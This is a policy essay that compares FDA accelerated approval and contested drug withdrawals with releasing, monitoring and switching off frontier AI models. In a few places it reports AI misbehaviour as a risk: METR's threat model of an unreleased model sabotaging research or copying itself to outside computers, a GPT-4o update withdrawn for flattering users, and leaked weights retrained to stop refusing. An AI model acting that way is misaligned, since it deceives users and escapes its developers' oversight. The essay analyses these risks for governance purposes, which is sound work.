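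More than half of the first trial's placebo group gave birth early, so it was reasonable to ask whether the drug helped women at higher risk. FDA's staff looked for a benefit among such women in the second trial and found none. They also noted that American women on placebo in the second trial gave birth early about as often as other American women with the same history, which suggests that the first trial's placebo group may have been unusual.

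Covis then proposed keeping Makena on sale for a smaller, high-risk group while it ran another study. Its evidence included an analysis of 87 women, which selected them after the results were known and used a new measure. FDA staff expected another randomised trial to take at least ten years, by which time the drug would have been on the market for more than 20 years.

The outside experts voted 15 to 0 that the second trial of Makena had not verified a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show the drug to be effective, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during a new study. Covis had argued that women would join a new trial more readily if the drug stayed on the market. The committee's patient representative doubted this, saying that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than risk being given a placebo.

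Witten's dates show how the 30 months were spent. The company asked for a hearing nine days after FDA's notice. FDA took ten months to grant the request, and the two sides then spent 14 months preparing, with disputes over documents and the questions for the committee. The hearing lasted three days, and the decision followed almost six months later.

FDA had already taken 19 months after the failed trial to propose withdrawal. When outside experts first considered the result in October 2019, they favoured withdrawal by only nine votes to seven. Makena stayed on sale for about four years after the trial failed. BioPharma Dive reported that FDA refused Covis's last request to postpone the withdrawal's effective date. The withdrawal made further distribution illegal, but FDA acknowledged that some of the drug had already been distributed and advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare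 provider.

### Pepaxto, and what seven months leaves out

Pepaxto treated multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in patients for whom at least four earlier treatments had failed. FDA approved it because the disease had responded in about 24 per cent of 97 patients. Ten weeks later, its maker, Oncopeptides, reported results from the confirmatory trial of 495 people. Median survival was 19.7 months on Pepaxto and 25.0 months on the comparison treatment. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) shows that chance could explain this gap, because the confidence interval included no difference. But the drug also did not significantly delay the cancer's progression, so it had no proven benefit to outweigh the risk that it may have shortened patients' lives.

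The company reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group after seeing the data, and under the new classification Pepaxto delayed progression by about two months. It also offered to restrict the drug to a narrower group while it was studied further, much as Covis had done. Peter Marks, the FDA official who decided the appeal, ruled that such analyses can suggest ideas for new trials but cannot confirm a benefit.

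FDA took only seven months to go from formal proposal to final decision, but it made the proposal in July 2023, more than two years after the trial had failed. In October 2021 Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States at FDA's request and asked the agency to withdraw the approval. In January 2022 the company took back that request. Outside experts voted 14 to 2 against the drug that September, and FDA formally proposed withdrawal ten months later, once the new law was in force. The final decision came more than 33 months after the trial failed.

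Patients were better protected than that figure suggests, because sales had stopped within six months of the result. Pepaxto was also an easy first case for the new procedure, since the company had no American sales to defend. Marks found the process much less agonising than earlier attempts, according to Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*. Richard Pazdur, who then led FDA's cancer work, pointed out that it had still taken more than 60 meetings. FDA has not yet used the new rules to complete a contested withdrawal of a popular drug that is still on sale.

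### Have withdrawals become faster?

Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. *Withdrawn*, FDA's list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, has the same total but slightly different dates. It puts the first six withdrawals between 2011 and 2013, and the other 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. In both sources, most of these withdrawals came within about five years.

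Withdrawals also came sooner after approval. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop, from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

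Some of this drop comes from the way the drugs are grouped. Sorting the uses on FDA's list by approval date gives almost exactly the figures Jenei and colleagues found, so they appear to have divided the uses into two periods by approval date. A use approved in 1999 could therefore be withdrawn up to 25 years later and still be counted, while one approved in 2020 had five years at most. If the later use's trial was still running at the end of 2024, it is left out of the average.

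It is fairer to compare only approvals old enough for some slower withdrawals to have happened. FDA's list includes 12 uses approved between 2014 and 2018, which lasted a median of about 4.6 years before withdrawal. That is still roughly half the earlier figure, although a few more slow withdrawals could raise it. The ten uses approved from 2019 onwards lasted a median of 2.6 years, but it is too early to conclude much from that.

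An approval can last for years before a confirmatory trial leads to its withdrawal. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. Its confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with a chemotherapy drug, or chemotherapy chosen by the doctor. Median survival was 8.7, 10.9 and 10.7 months respectively (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced these results in June 2026, said in August that it would ask for this use to be removed, and lost the approval for it on 30 September.

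Removing this use of Zepzelca took less than four months from the announcement, but the use had been approved for more than six years, longer than any of the ten withdrawn uses that FDA had approved since 2019. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the trial. Zepzelca is still sold as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

Even a shorter wait before withdrawal exposes many people. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a study of three cancer drugs, each of which lost approval for some uses after a negative trial. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 46 months, and in that time about 26 per cent of patients starting treatment for the relevant cancers received one of these drugs instead of standard care. Doctors do not always wait for FDA to act, however, and use of the drugs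 began to fall after the negative trial result. Publishing a negative result can therefore reduce use before a regulator withdraws approval, provided that the company publishes it promptly and doctors have another treatment to offer.

### When the decision did not follow the evidence

Ocaliva is a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016, and the EU authorised it conditionally the same year. The confirmatory trial did not show that it reduced deaths, liver transplants or other serious outcomes. Its maker, Intercept, argued from medical records that patients on the drug had done better than untreated patients, but this comparison can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. Some patients on Ocaliva also suffered serious liver injuries.

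The two regulators had much the same evidence but acted at different speeds. EMA recommended revoking the authorisation in June 2024, and the European Commission did so around the end of that summer. Advanz Pharma, which sold the drug in Europe, got a court to suspend the revocation temporarily, but it took effect in late November. In the United States, outside experts voted that the data did not support full approval, and FDA refused to grant it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the agency still left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data. In 2025 FDA identified further safety problems and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug. Intercept did so in September, about ten months after the revocation took effect in Europe.

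FDA's decision to wait was not obviously wrong at the time, since the trial was hard to interpret and patients had few alternatives. But the drug stayed on sale under the lower standard after failing to earn full approval, and the agency acted only when the evidence of harm grew stronger.

FDA widened access to Elevidys after its confirmatory trial failed. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy from Sarepta, the maker of Exondys 51, and a single infusion costs $3.2 million. FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some secondary measures looked better, including how quickly children could get up from the floor, but the trial was not designed to settle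 whether the treatment improved them.

Parents and patients' groups argued that these small gains mattered to them. In 2024 FDA converted the approval to a full one for patients who could walk and added an accelerated approval for those who could not. Some patients then died of acute liver failure after treatment. The first two were teenage boys in the newly added group, who could no longer walk.

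In July 2025 FDA demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments of the therapy. It did not use the withdrawal procedure that Congress had reformed, and families protested at the sudden loss of access. Within about ten days the agency allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues argue from this that regulators should keep to formal procedures, which give patients time to comment and prepare. That is fair for a drug that merely fails to work, but if a drug may be killing people, a regulator needs some way to stop sales first and hold the discussion afterwards.

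### Withdrawal in Europe

The EU's clearest success in withdrawing a drug is Lartruvo, a treatment for soft tissue sarcoma, a group of cancers that includes tumours of muscle and fat. Its conditional authorisation in 2016 rested on one small trial in which patients given the drug lived longer. Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, describe the follow-up trial of 509 patients, in which adding Lartruvo to chemotherapy did not prolong life. The maker, Eli Lilly, told EMA the preliminary results in January 2019, a year before the final report was due, and in April EMA recommended revoking the authorisation. FDA's list dates the American withdrawal to February 2020, but Eli Lilly did not contest it, and the dates on that list often reflect paperwork.

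Lartruvo's withdrawal was also unusual. Manellari and colleagues followed 71 conditional authorisations, excluding vaccines, to November 2022. Companies or regulators had ended three of them before conversion to standard authorisation, Lartruvo's and two others that ended for commercial reasons. Manellari and colleagues conclude that EMA judges benefits and risks well, but the count is also consistent with European regulators seldom acting on disappointing evidence.

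Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, makes the less flattering explanation more plausible. It received a conditional authorisation in 2014, which the Commission had renewed more than seven times by 2022. In September 2023, EMA's scientific committee recommended against another renewal because the follow-up trial had not confirmed a benefit. The maker, PTC Therapeutics, asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024.

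PTC and patients' groups pointed to a registry in which treated boys seemed to keep walking for years longer than untreated boys in a separate study. The committee thought the comparison too unreliable to outweigh the trial. In May 2024 the Commission sent the case back and asked the committee to consider the full range of evidence again. The committee recommended against renewal twice more. The Commission declined to renew in March 2025, but noted that individual countries could use national exemptions to let patients continue treatment.

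The one-year limit on a conditional authorisation makes regulators review a drug every year, but doesn't require them to withdraw it. If the company applies for renewal in time, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides, so the drug Translarna remained on sale for 18 months after the first negative recommendation.

### Who resists removal, and why

Patients have the most sympathetic reasons for wanting to keep a drug. Those who speak at hearings have often done well, and they naturally credit the drug. Several women told the Makena hearing that the drug had helped them. They may have been right, but 78 per cent of the women on placebo in the second trial also reached 37 weeks, so a healthy full-term baby was the most likely outcome either way. A family that loses a drug for a progressive disease such as Duchenne may have no comparable replacement, and the child may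 lose the ability to walk before a better trial is finished.

Companies defend their revenue, and for a small firm the drug may be its only product. They also tend to believe that their drug works. Someone who has spent ten years on a drug can easily think that the trial enrolled the wrong patients, and occasionally that is true. This is why both Covis and Oncopeptides looked for a subgroup in which their drug worked.

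Doctors dislike having no treatment to offer, and Covis said that numerous medical organisations supported keeping Makena. The company warned that if the drug was withdrawn, pharmacies would mix their own versions under looser manufacturing rules. It also argued that withdrawal would most harm minority women, who have more premature births. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician on the committee, replied, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work."

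Ellenberg also said that the two trials left researchers knowing no more about Makena than they did before anyone had studied it. When a drug is up for approval, that uncertainty counts against the company, which has to show that its drug works. After years of routine use, many people expect the regulator to show that the drug doesn't work, even though the law still puts the burden of proof on the company. One committee member abstained on whether Makena was effective, explaining that nobody could say it was ineffective either.

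### Switching off an AI model

Withdrawing an AI model is much easier in practice than withdrawing a drug if the model runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can stop it for everyone within minutes, whereas a withdrawn drug can remain in pharmacies. The developer can also restrict access to certain customers, stop the model from using outside tools, or return to an earlier version. Once the developer disables a function, users cannot keep using it the way doctors can keep prescribing Avastin for a use that FDA has removed.

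Keeping a model withdrawn may be harder than withdrawing it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some described losing it as a bereavement. Others had built their work around it. Within about a day, Sam Altman announced that paying subscribers would get it back. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By the company's count, only about one user in a thousand still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

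OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little reason not to restore the model when users objected. It might have refused if the model had been helping people to make weapons. The episode is still a warning about less dramatic harms. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered users too much, and some of what people fought to keep in August was probably a milder form of that flattery. These users also had a newer and generally more capable replacement from the first day, unlike the women who lost Makena.

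A business that has built a model into its software needs time to test a substitute, and developers usually promise weeks or months of notice before retiring a model. Such notice is sensible for routine retirements, but an emergency withdrawal would leave these customers without a service overnight. The developer also normally decides whether to withdraw a model and loses revenue by doing so, whereas FDA had no sales to protect in the drug cases.

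A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down the copies, but people had already downloaded them and kept sharing them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

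A developer can still limit the damage somewhat by no longer offering the files, asking the main hosting sites to remove them, and warning people who use the model in good faith. The largest models need expensive hardware, so cloud computing companies could refuse to run one that proved dangerous. But these measures don't affect copies on private machines, and the people most determined to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it. The Makena left in pharmacies in April 2023 would eventually run out or expire, whereas model weights can be used indefinitely and copied for almost nothing.

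Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, is the closest medical parallel to a model with published weights. Nearly 1,000 patients had received it by July 2025, and halting shipments could not help them because a gene therapy cannot be removed from the body. Halting shipments could still prevent new exposures, but a developer cannot stop published weights from spreading, because anyone with a copy can make more.

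Even a model kept on the developer's own computers can become impossible to withdraw if someone steals the weights. A company that releases a model early because it expects to be able to switch it off is therefore also relying on its security against thieves, including foreign governments.

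## Does an AI model resemble a drug closely enough?

Drug approval works partly because of easily overlooked facts about the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, listed those facts and asked whether they also hold for frontier AI. They thought the conditions for an FDA-style system might not exist yet. They wrote about approval in general, so they did not discuss some differences that matter mainly when a regulator allows a product onto the market early.

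They define "approval regulation" as a combination of two powers. The regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow it. These powers strengthen each other because companies follow the testing rules to get permission, and the tests give the regulator the data it needs to make an informed decision. A company that expects a demanding regulator also tests more than it otherwise would.

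The United States has no drug-style approval system for AI models, although the White House considered one in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which developers would release models once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme. A developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials cannot use the order to block a model's release.

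### The conditions for approval

A regulator needs an identifiable product. In medicine this is the molecule, which a company registers before testing it in people and cannot substantially change after approval without going back to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell found no equally clear unit in AI. Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this approach assumes capability comes mainly from ever larger pretraining, the initial stage of training, and that recent events have undermined that assumption.

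Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same analysis, warned that a broad definition of which models to inspect would spread inspectors so thinly that they missed dangerous ones, while a narrow definition would let dangerous models escape inspection. The June order takes a more direct approach by requiring the National Security Agency to set a threshold based on what a model can do, though only in cybersecurity.

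The regulator also has to know which companies to hold responsible. Every new drug has a "sponsor", the company that submits the application and answers for the drug afterwards. High costs and patents keep the sponsors few and visible, and doctors control most of the drug's use. Frontier AI meets this condition fairly well at the top of the industry. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. But many other companies adapt these models and build them into products, often without the staff or inside information to assess the risks. AI also has no profession that controls its use as doctors control the use of drugs.

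Carpenter and Ezell see perhaps the worst fit between AI models and drugs in how measurable their risks are. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how likely it is and what it leads to. A drug can still cause unexpected harm, but regulators know where to look for most of the danger. With AI, people can list some possible disasters but can't estimate how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.

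Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators use, in which an institution works out whether it would survive an imagined crisis. The tests done before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers face the same difficulty, since they mostly test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

This problem is smaller in some areas than in others. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is relatively easy to test, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much more contested. That seems right about capabilities, but even a good hacking test does not show how often criminals will succeed with the model or how much damage they will do.

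Outsiders must also be able to see that the company has done the tests. Drug trials are registered and take place in hospitals, with outside doctors and statisticians involved. Even so, oversight weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Regulators watch banks much more closely. They see hundreds of indicators every quarter, and US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

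AI developers run most of their tests on their own computers and choose what to publish, though this has begun to change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, the company he leads, has started working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These measures let outsiders see more, but they are voluntary.

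Finally, the regulator must be able to stop companies from evading it. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers generally won't pay for them. An AI developer, however, might train a model secretly or move to a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell think that governments could detect the largest training runs, because these need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Cheaper training methods would make detection harder. They also think that countries need to align their rules more closely for AI than for drugs, since a dangerous model could do harm far beyond the country that allowed it. The voluntary American scheme hardly tests any of this because, as Just Security points out, it cannot bind a developer that chooses not to take part.

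### Could the conditions develop?

Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that AI approval is impossible. Drug regulation also lacked its present advantages at first. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them before they were sold. The government gained that power in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness only in 1962. In the meantime, pharmacologists and statisticians worked out how to run informative trials, and regulators learned from crises. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but moved towards the American ones.

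On this view, lighter rules can help regulators write stricter ones later. If developers have to register models and report incidents, regulators learn which definitions work and which tests predict trouble. Legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for a bill.

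The historical argument is weakest on timing. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that drug approval took most of a century to develop and that the worst AI harms could arrive before a gradual process had finished. A country can recover from a poisoned medicine and write a better law afterwards, but it may not have that chance after every AI failure.

### What early release leaves unproven

When the FDA grants accelerated approval, the main thing the company still has to prove is that the drug helps patients. If the drug doesn't work, patients have suffered side effects for nothing and may have missed a better treatment, but the FDA had a fair idea of most of those side effects when it approved the drug.

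Accelerated approval mostly postpones evidence about whether a drug benefits patients, whereas releasing an AI model early mostly postpones evidence about its safety. Users often learn within minutes whether a model is useful, for example by running a program it wrote. It takes much longer to find out whether the model will do serious harm.

That evidence is also harder to complete. A trial of benefit can reach an answer by comparing two groups of patients, but to show that a failure is rare, a developer has to collect a large number of cases in which it didn't happen. As a rough rule, if *n* independent cases contain no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a model behaves dangerously in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer would therefore need about three million conversations without a failure. Users of a popular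 model could generate that many within hours, but a person or a reliable program would have to check them all, and the result would cover only the dangers the checkers could recognise.

The contrast with drugs is only partial. A confirmatory trial that measures survival tests benefit and safety together, because deaths caused by the drug count against it. Pepaxto may have shortened patients' lives, and evidence of this emerged only after the FDA had approved it.

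The drug pathways also limit the risk of early approval to people with serious diseases and poor alternatives, while frontier AI has no such limit. Most people waiting for a new model can use the previous one, so they lose only the improvement during a delay.

That difference could be very important to a few users, such as a hospital that might need the best available model to find flaws in its software before attackers do. The June order provides for giving selected partners early access to the most capable hacking models so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Like accelerated approval, this puts the people with the strongest need first. A developer could defend early access for them much as the FDA defends it for dying patients, but that would not justify releasing the same model to everyone.

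A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug bears most of the risk, stands to gain if it works, and can refuse it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that patients' consent is often poorly informed, but doctors could largely correct this by explaining what remains unproven. No similar remedy exists for AI, because the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and medical devices, whereas a company with a powerful model can put the public at risk without people's knowledge or consent.

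Some medicines also affect people who don't take them. Overuse of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, and Carpenter and Ezell mention infections transmitted by biological products, though specialists know many of the warning signs. Harm to outsiders is the exception in medicine but central to worries about frontier AI. When users get the benefit and strangers bear much of the risk, a model's popularity is poor evidence that releasing it was worthwhile. This is a good reason to give a public body some say in whether a model is released, and to require more proof of safety than accelerated approval does.

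### A product that keeps changing

Makena contained the same hormone when it failed its second trial in 2019 as when the FDA approved it in 2011, so the new result was evidence about the approved drug. Carpenter's draft explains that researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients only if the product and the way people use it are similar enough to compare.

An AI model may not stay the same for long enough. Suppose a developer monitors a model for two months and updates it near the end:

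| | Conversations | Serious failures | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 9 million | 9 | 1 |
| After the update | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Combined | 10 million | 19 | 1.9 |

The combined figure suggests a failure rate of about two per million, but the current system fails five times as often. Adding more data from before the update would make the estimate less accurate, even though it would look more precise.

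Other companies can change the model as well. They often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such changes can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The original developer cannot foresee every change, and the company making the change may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk. A modified version could then cause harm while reports about the original looked reassuring.

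A model's risk also depends on which systems it can use. A model that can only write text becomes far more dangerous if someone connects it to a company's payment system, even though its weights are the same. Its earlier conversations would provide little evidence of how it handles money.

Future models may also learn while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers currently freeze a model's weights before release. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks up stored text without changing its weights. Under "continual learning", ordinary use would change them.

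The Initiative gives the example of a programming assistant that refuses to help with hacking when evaluators test it. After release, some users object that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who object usually deserve help, so it gradually refuses less. The original test results no longer describe its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale and was probably still some way off by the standards of AI forecasts.

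For now, developers can deal with much of this by keeping dated versions of a model, recording which version and tools were involved in each failure, and repeating the important tests after a change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's existing procedure for AI medical devices that change after authorisation. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer states in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will check them.

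Such a plan suits a device that reads scans, because the device's task stays the same while its software improves. It would be harder to write one for a general-purpose model, whose next version may do things nobody planned for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also finds that the FDA's monitoring of these devices after authorisation is weaker than its review beforehand, and depends heavily on manufacturers' reports.

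### Danger before release

A drug that never reaches the market usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize it and put it to another purpose. But the company that developed an unreleased AI model may already be using it every day, and thieves may want it.

METR describes several ways such a model could cause harm. Thieves could steal its weights. An employee could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. It could start doing so during training. The company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but someone may still steal the weights as long as the company stores them.

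A review just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR still considers that review necessary, but it also wants companies to test a model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it widely, and to secure the weights before building anything more powerful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier. At first, companies would notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and they might eventually need approval to begin, as companies do for rocket launches. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and much of that work would happen inside the developer's own offices.

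An AI model can endanger the public before it is released, which weakens the drug analogy for people who want full proof before release. When the FDA keeps an unsafe drug off the market, it protects almost everyone outside the trials. But a developer that kept its best model private for a year and used it to build the next one could obey a strict release rule and still expose the public to considerable danger. Outsiders would also know less about the model than if some of them had been able to use it.

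### A seller with revenue to protect

The comparison is much stronger for companies' incentives. A company that already earns money from a product has a reason to put off a study that could restrict sales, whether the product is a drug or an AI model.

In some respects, follow-up studies are easier to enforce for drugs than for AI models. The FDA knows which product it approved, which company owes the study and when the study is due, and it can end the approval. Even so, companies finished about half of their confirmatory trials late. AI developers have fewer obligations and work under less observation, so anyone who expects them to do better should have a specific reason. Their studies are easier to do without patients to recruit, but they have no more desire than drug companies to find an unwelcome result.

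Competition could supply some of the missing motive. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices after hearing that job candidates chose Anthropic because of them. He has a stake in this account, but his recruiting experience makes it worth taking seriously. He evidently doesn't think competition is enough, since he also wants legislation and, according to Stanton, has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

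Carpenter and Ezell identify another incentive. Drug companies make more money from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive was probably weakest for small companies with little else to sell, such as the maker of Pepaxto. If a regulator could refuse new releases, the incentive could be stronger in AI than in medicine, because a developer that neglected a promised study would want to release another model within months.

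## Which harms can deployment reveal in time, and when is early release worth the risk?

A developer can learn about a harm from deployment only if it happens often enough to appear, someone recognises it, and an investigator can connect it to the model. The discovery comes in time only if the developer can undo the damage or stop it while it is still small. The table applies these tests to four ways an AI model might hurt people, and its entries are rough judgements.

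| Harm | Does it happen often? | Do people recognise it? | Can anyone trace it to the model? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty computer code | Yes | Usually, when the program fails | Yes | Usually |
| Fraudulent messages | Yes | Some victims do | The developer may, from its logs | Sometimes, with a refund |
| Emotional dependence | Perhaps | Often not | With difficulty | Partly |
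| Help with a biological weapon | Very rarely | Perhaps only after an attack | Perhaps | No |

Deployment is very good at revealing problems like faulty code, but close to useless for finding out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic. Emotional dependence is also difficult to assess this way, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Heavy use and unhappiness would then go together even if the model did no harm. To find out whether the model contributes to the unhappiness, researchers need a comparison group, which ordinary use doesn't supply.

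### How many uses it takes to see a harm

The main advantage of real use over testing is that there is more of it. Suppose a harm occurs with probability *r* in each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no cases in *n* uses is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so if *n* uses produce no cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

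If a million test conversations show no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is still three in a million. If a harm occurs once in ten million conversations, a million tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A billion real conversations would produce about 100 cases.

Users and staff still have to notice these cases. If they recognise and report only one in 100, the developer will hear of about one. The billion conversations then provide only as much evidence as ten million would with complete reporting. If no cases are reported, the developer can rule out only harms more frequent than about three in ten million.

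Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators can use statistics of this kind because the tests they require usually produce enough side effects to count. Tavneos is a fairly easy test of learning from use, because doctors began to see liver damage in patients taking it, and liver damage is one of the risks regulators know best.

### Tavneos

Tavneos (avacopan) treats a group of rare diseases that inflame small blood vessels and often damage the kidneys. The FDA gave it ordinary rather than accelerated approval in October 2021, but required a safety study afterwards because safety data were limited.

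According to FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the primary review team did not recommend approval and the 18 outside advisers were split. More senior officials approved the drug, reasoning that the disease was rare, patients needed less toxic treatments, and the main trial had shown a significant benefit.

The required study was supposed to look for liver injury, among other things, but it had enrolled only 21 of its 300 patients by autumn 2025. Hilzenrath found that FDA's database still listed it as delayed in August 2026. If all 21 patients took Tavneos and none had a particular complication, that would rule out only rates above about 13 per cent. Even 300 such patients would rule out only rates above 1 per cent.

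The evidence came first from ordinary use of the drug. FDA (2026) searched the company's safety database, the medical literature and its own reporting system for cases up to October 2024. It found 76 cases of liver injury with reasonable evidence that Tavneos had contributed, including 54 patients who were hospitalized and eight who died. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the ducts that drain bile from the liver disappear, and three of them died. FDA had known since the trials that Tavneos could injure the liver, but the syndrome and the deaths were new.

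Doctors could recognise the injuries fairly easily from blood tests, and a biopsy could confirm the syndrome. Establishing the cause was harder because these patients also take other powerful drugs. The timing helped, since the injury began a median of 46 days after the first dose, but the FDA classed the link to Tavneos as probable in only four cases and possible in the other 72.

Sixty-six of the cases came from Japan and only five from the United States. Amgen, which bought the drug's maker, ChemoCentryx, in 2022, says it knows of no deaths linked to serious liver injury among more than 8,000 patients treated in the United States (Amgen, 2026). If doctors had recognised and reported every death, the rule of three would put the American death rate below about one in 2,700. But doctors miss some cases and don't report others, so the evidence is weaker than that. We also can't infer much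 from it about older Japanese patients, who seem to be at much higher risk, because a serious danger to one group of users may not show up in another.

Warnings came slowly even after the cases had accumulated. The FDA issued a public alert in March 2026, almost 18 months after the last reports it had analysed. Amgen had proposed an update to the American label in 2024, and a stronger warning took effect in May 2026.

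Years of use did not reveal that the evidence for Tavneos's benefit was unsound. The main trial randomly assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or to prednisone, a steroid. In the first analysis, in November 2019, Tavneos had no statistically significant advantage in keeping patients in remission for a year (p = 0.10). "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer wrote to a colleague.

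The two men, who could see which treatment each patient had received, picked nine patients for reassessment. A specialist who did not know the treatments reclassified five of those on Tavneos as in sustained remission. The advantage then became statistically significant (p = 0.01). According to the FDA, the company submitted only the second analysis and never disclosed the first.

An expert report filed in a shareholders' lawsuit in May 2025 revealed the first analysis, more than three and a half years after Tavneos went on sale. Doctors could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because patients take the drug alongside other treatments and many recover with or without it. In the trial, about two-thirds of patients in each group were in remission after six months.

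Amgen (2026) disputes FDA's conclusion. The company paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the trial without knowing who had taken Tavneos. Duke found sustained remission in 61.4 per cent of Tavneos patients and 52.4 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Patients on Tavneos also took far fewer steroids, which matters because steroids can cause diabetes and brittle bones. Amgen adds that in published studies of ordinary use, 87 per cent of patients were in remission at six months. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have been in remission on standard treatment alone.

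FDA replies that every reanalysis of the same data adds another chance of a false positive. It had also told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that Tavneos would have to do better than steroids at 52 weeks. Its objection to rescuing the old trial is persuasive. The drug may still be useful, but only a new trial could show that convincingly.

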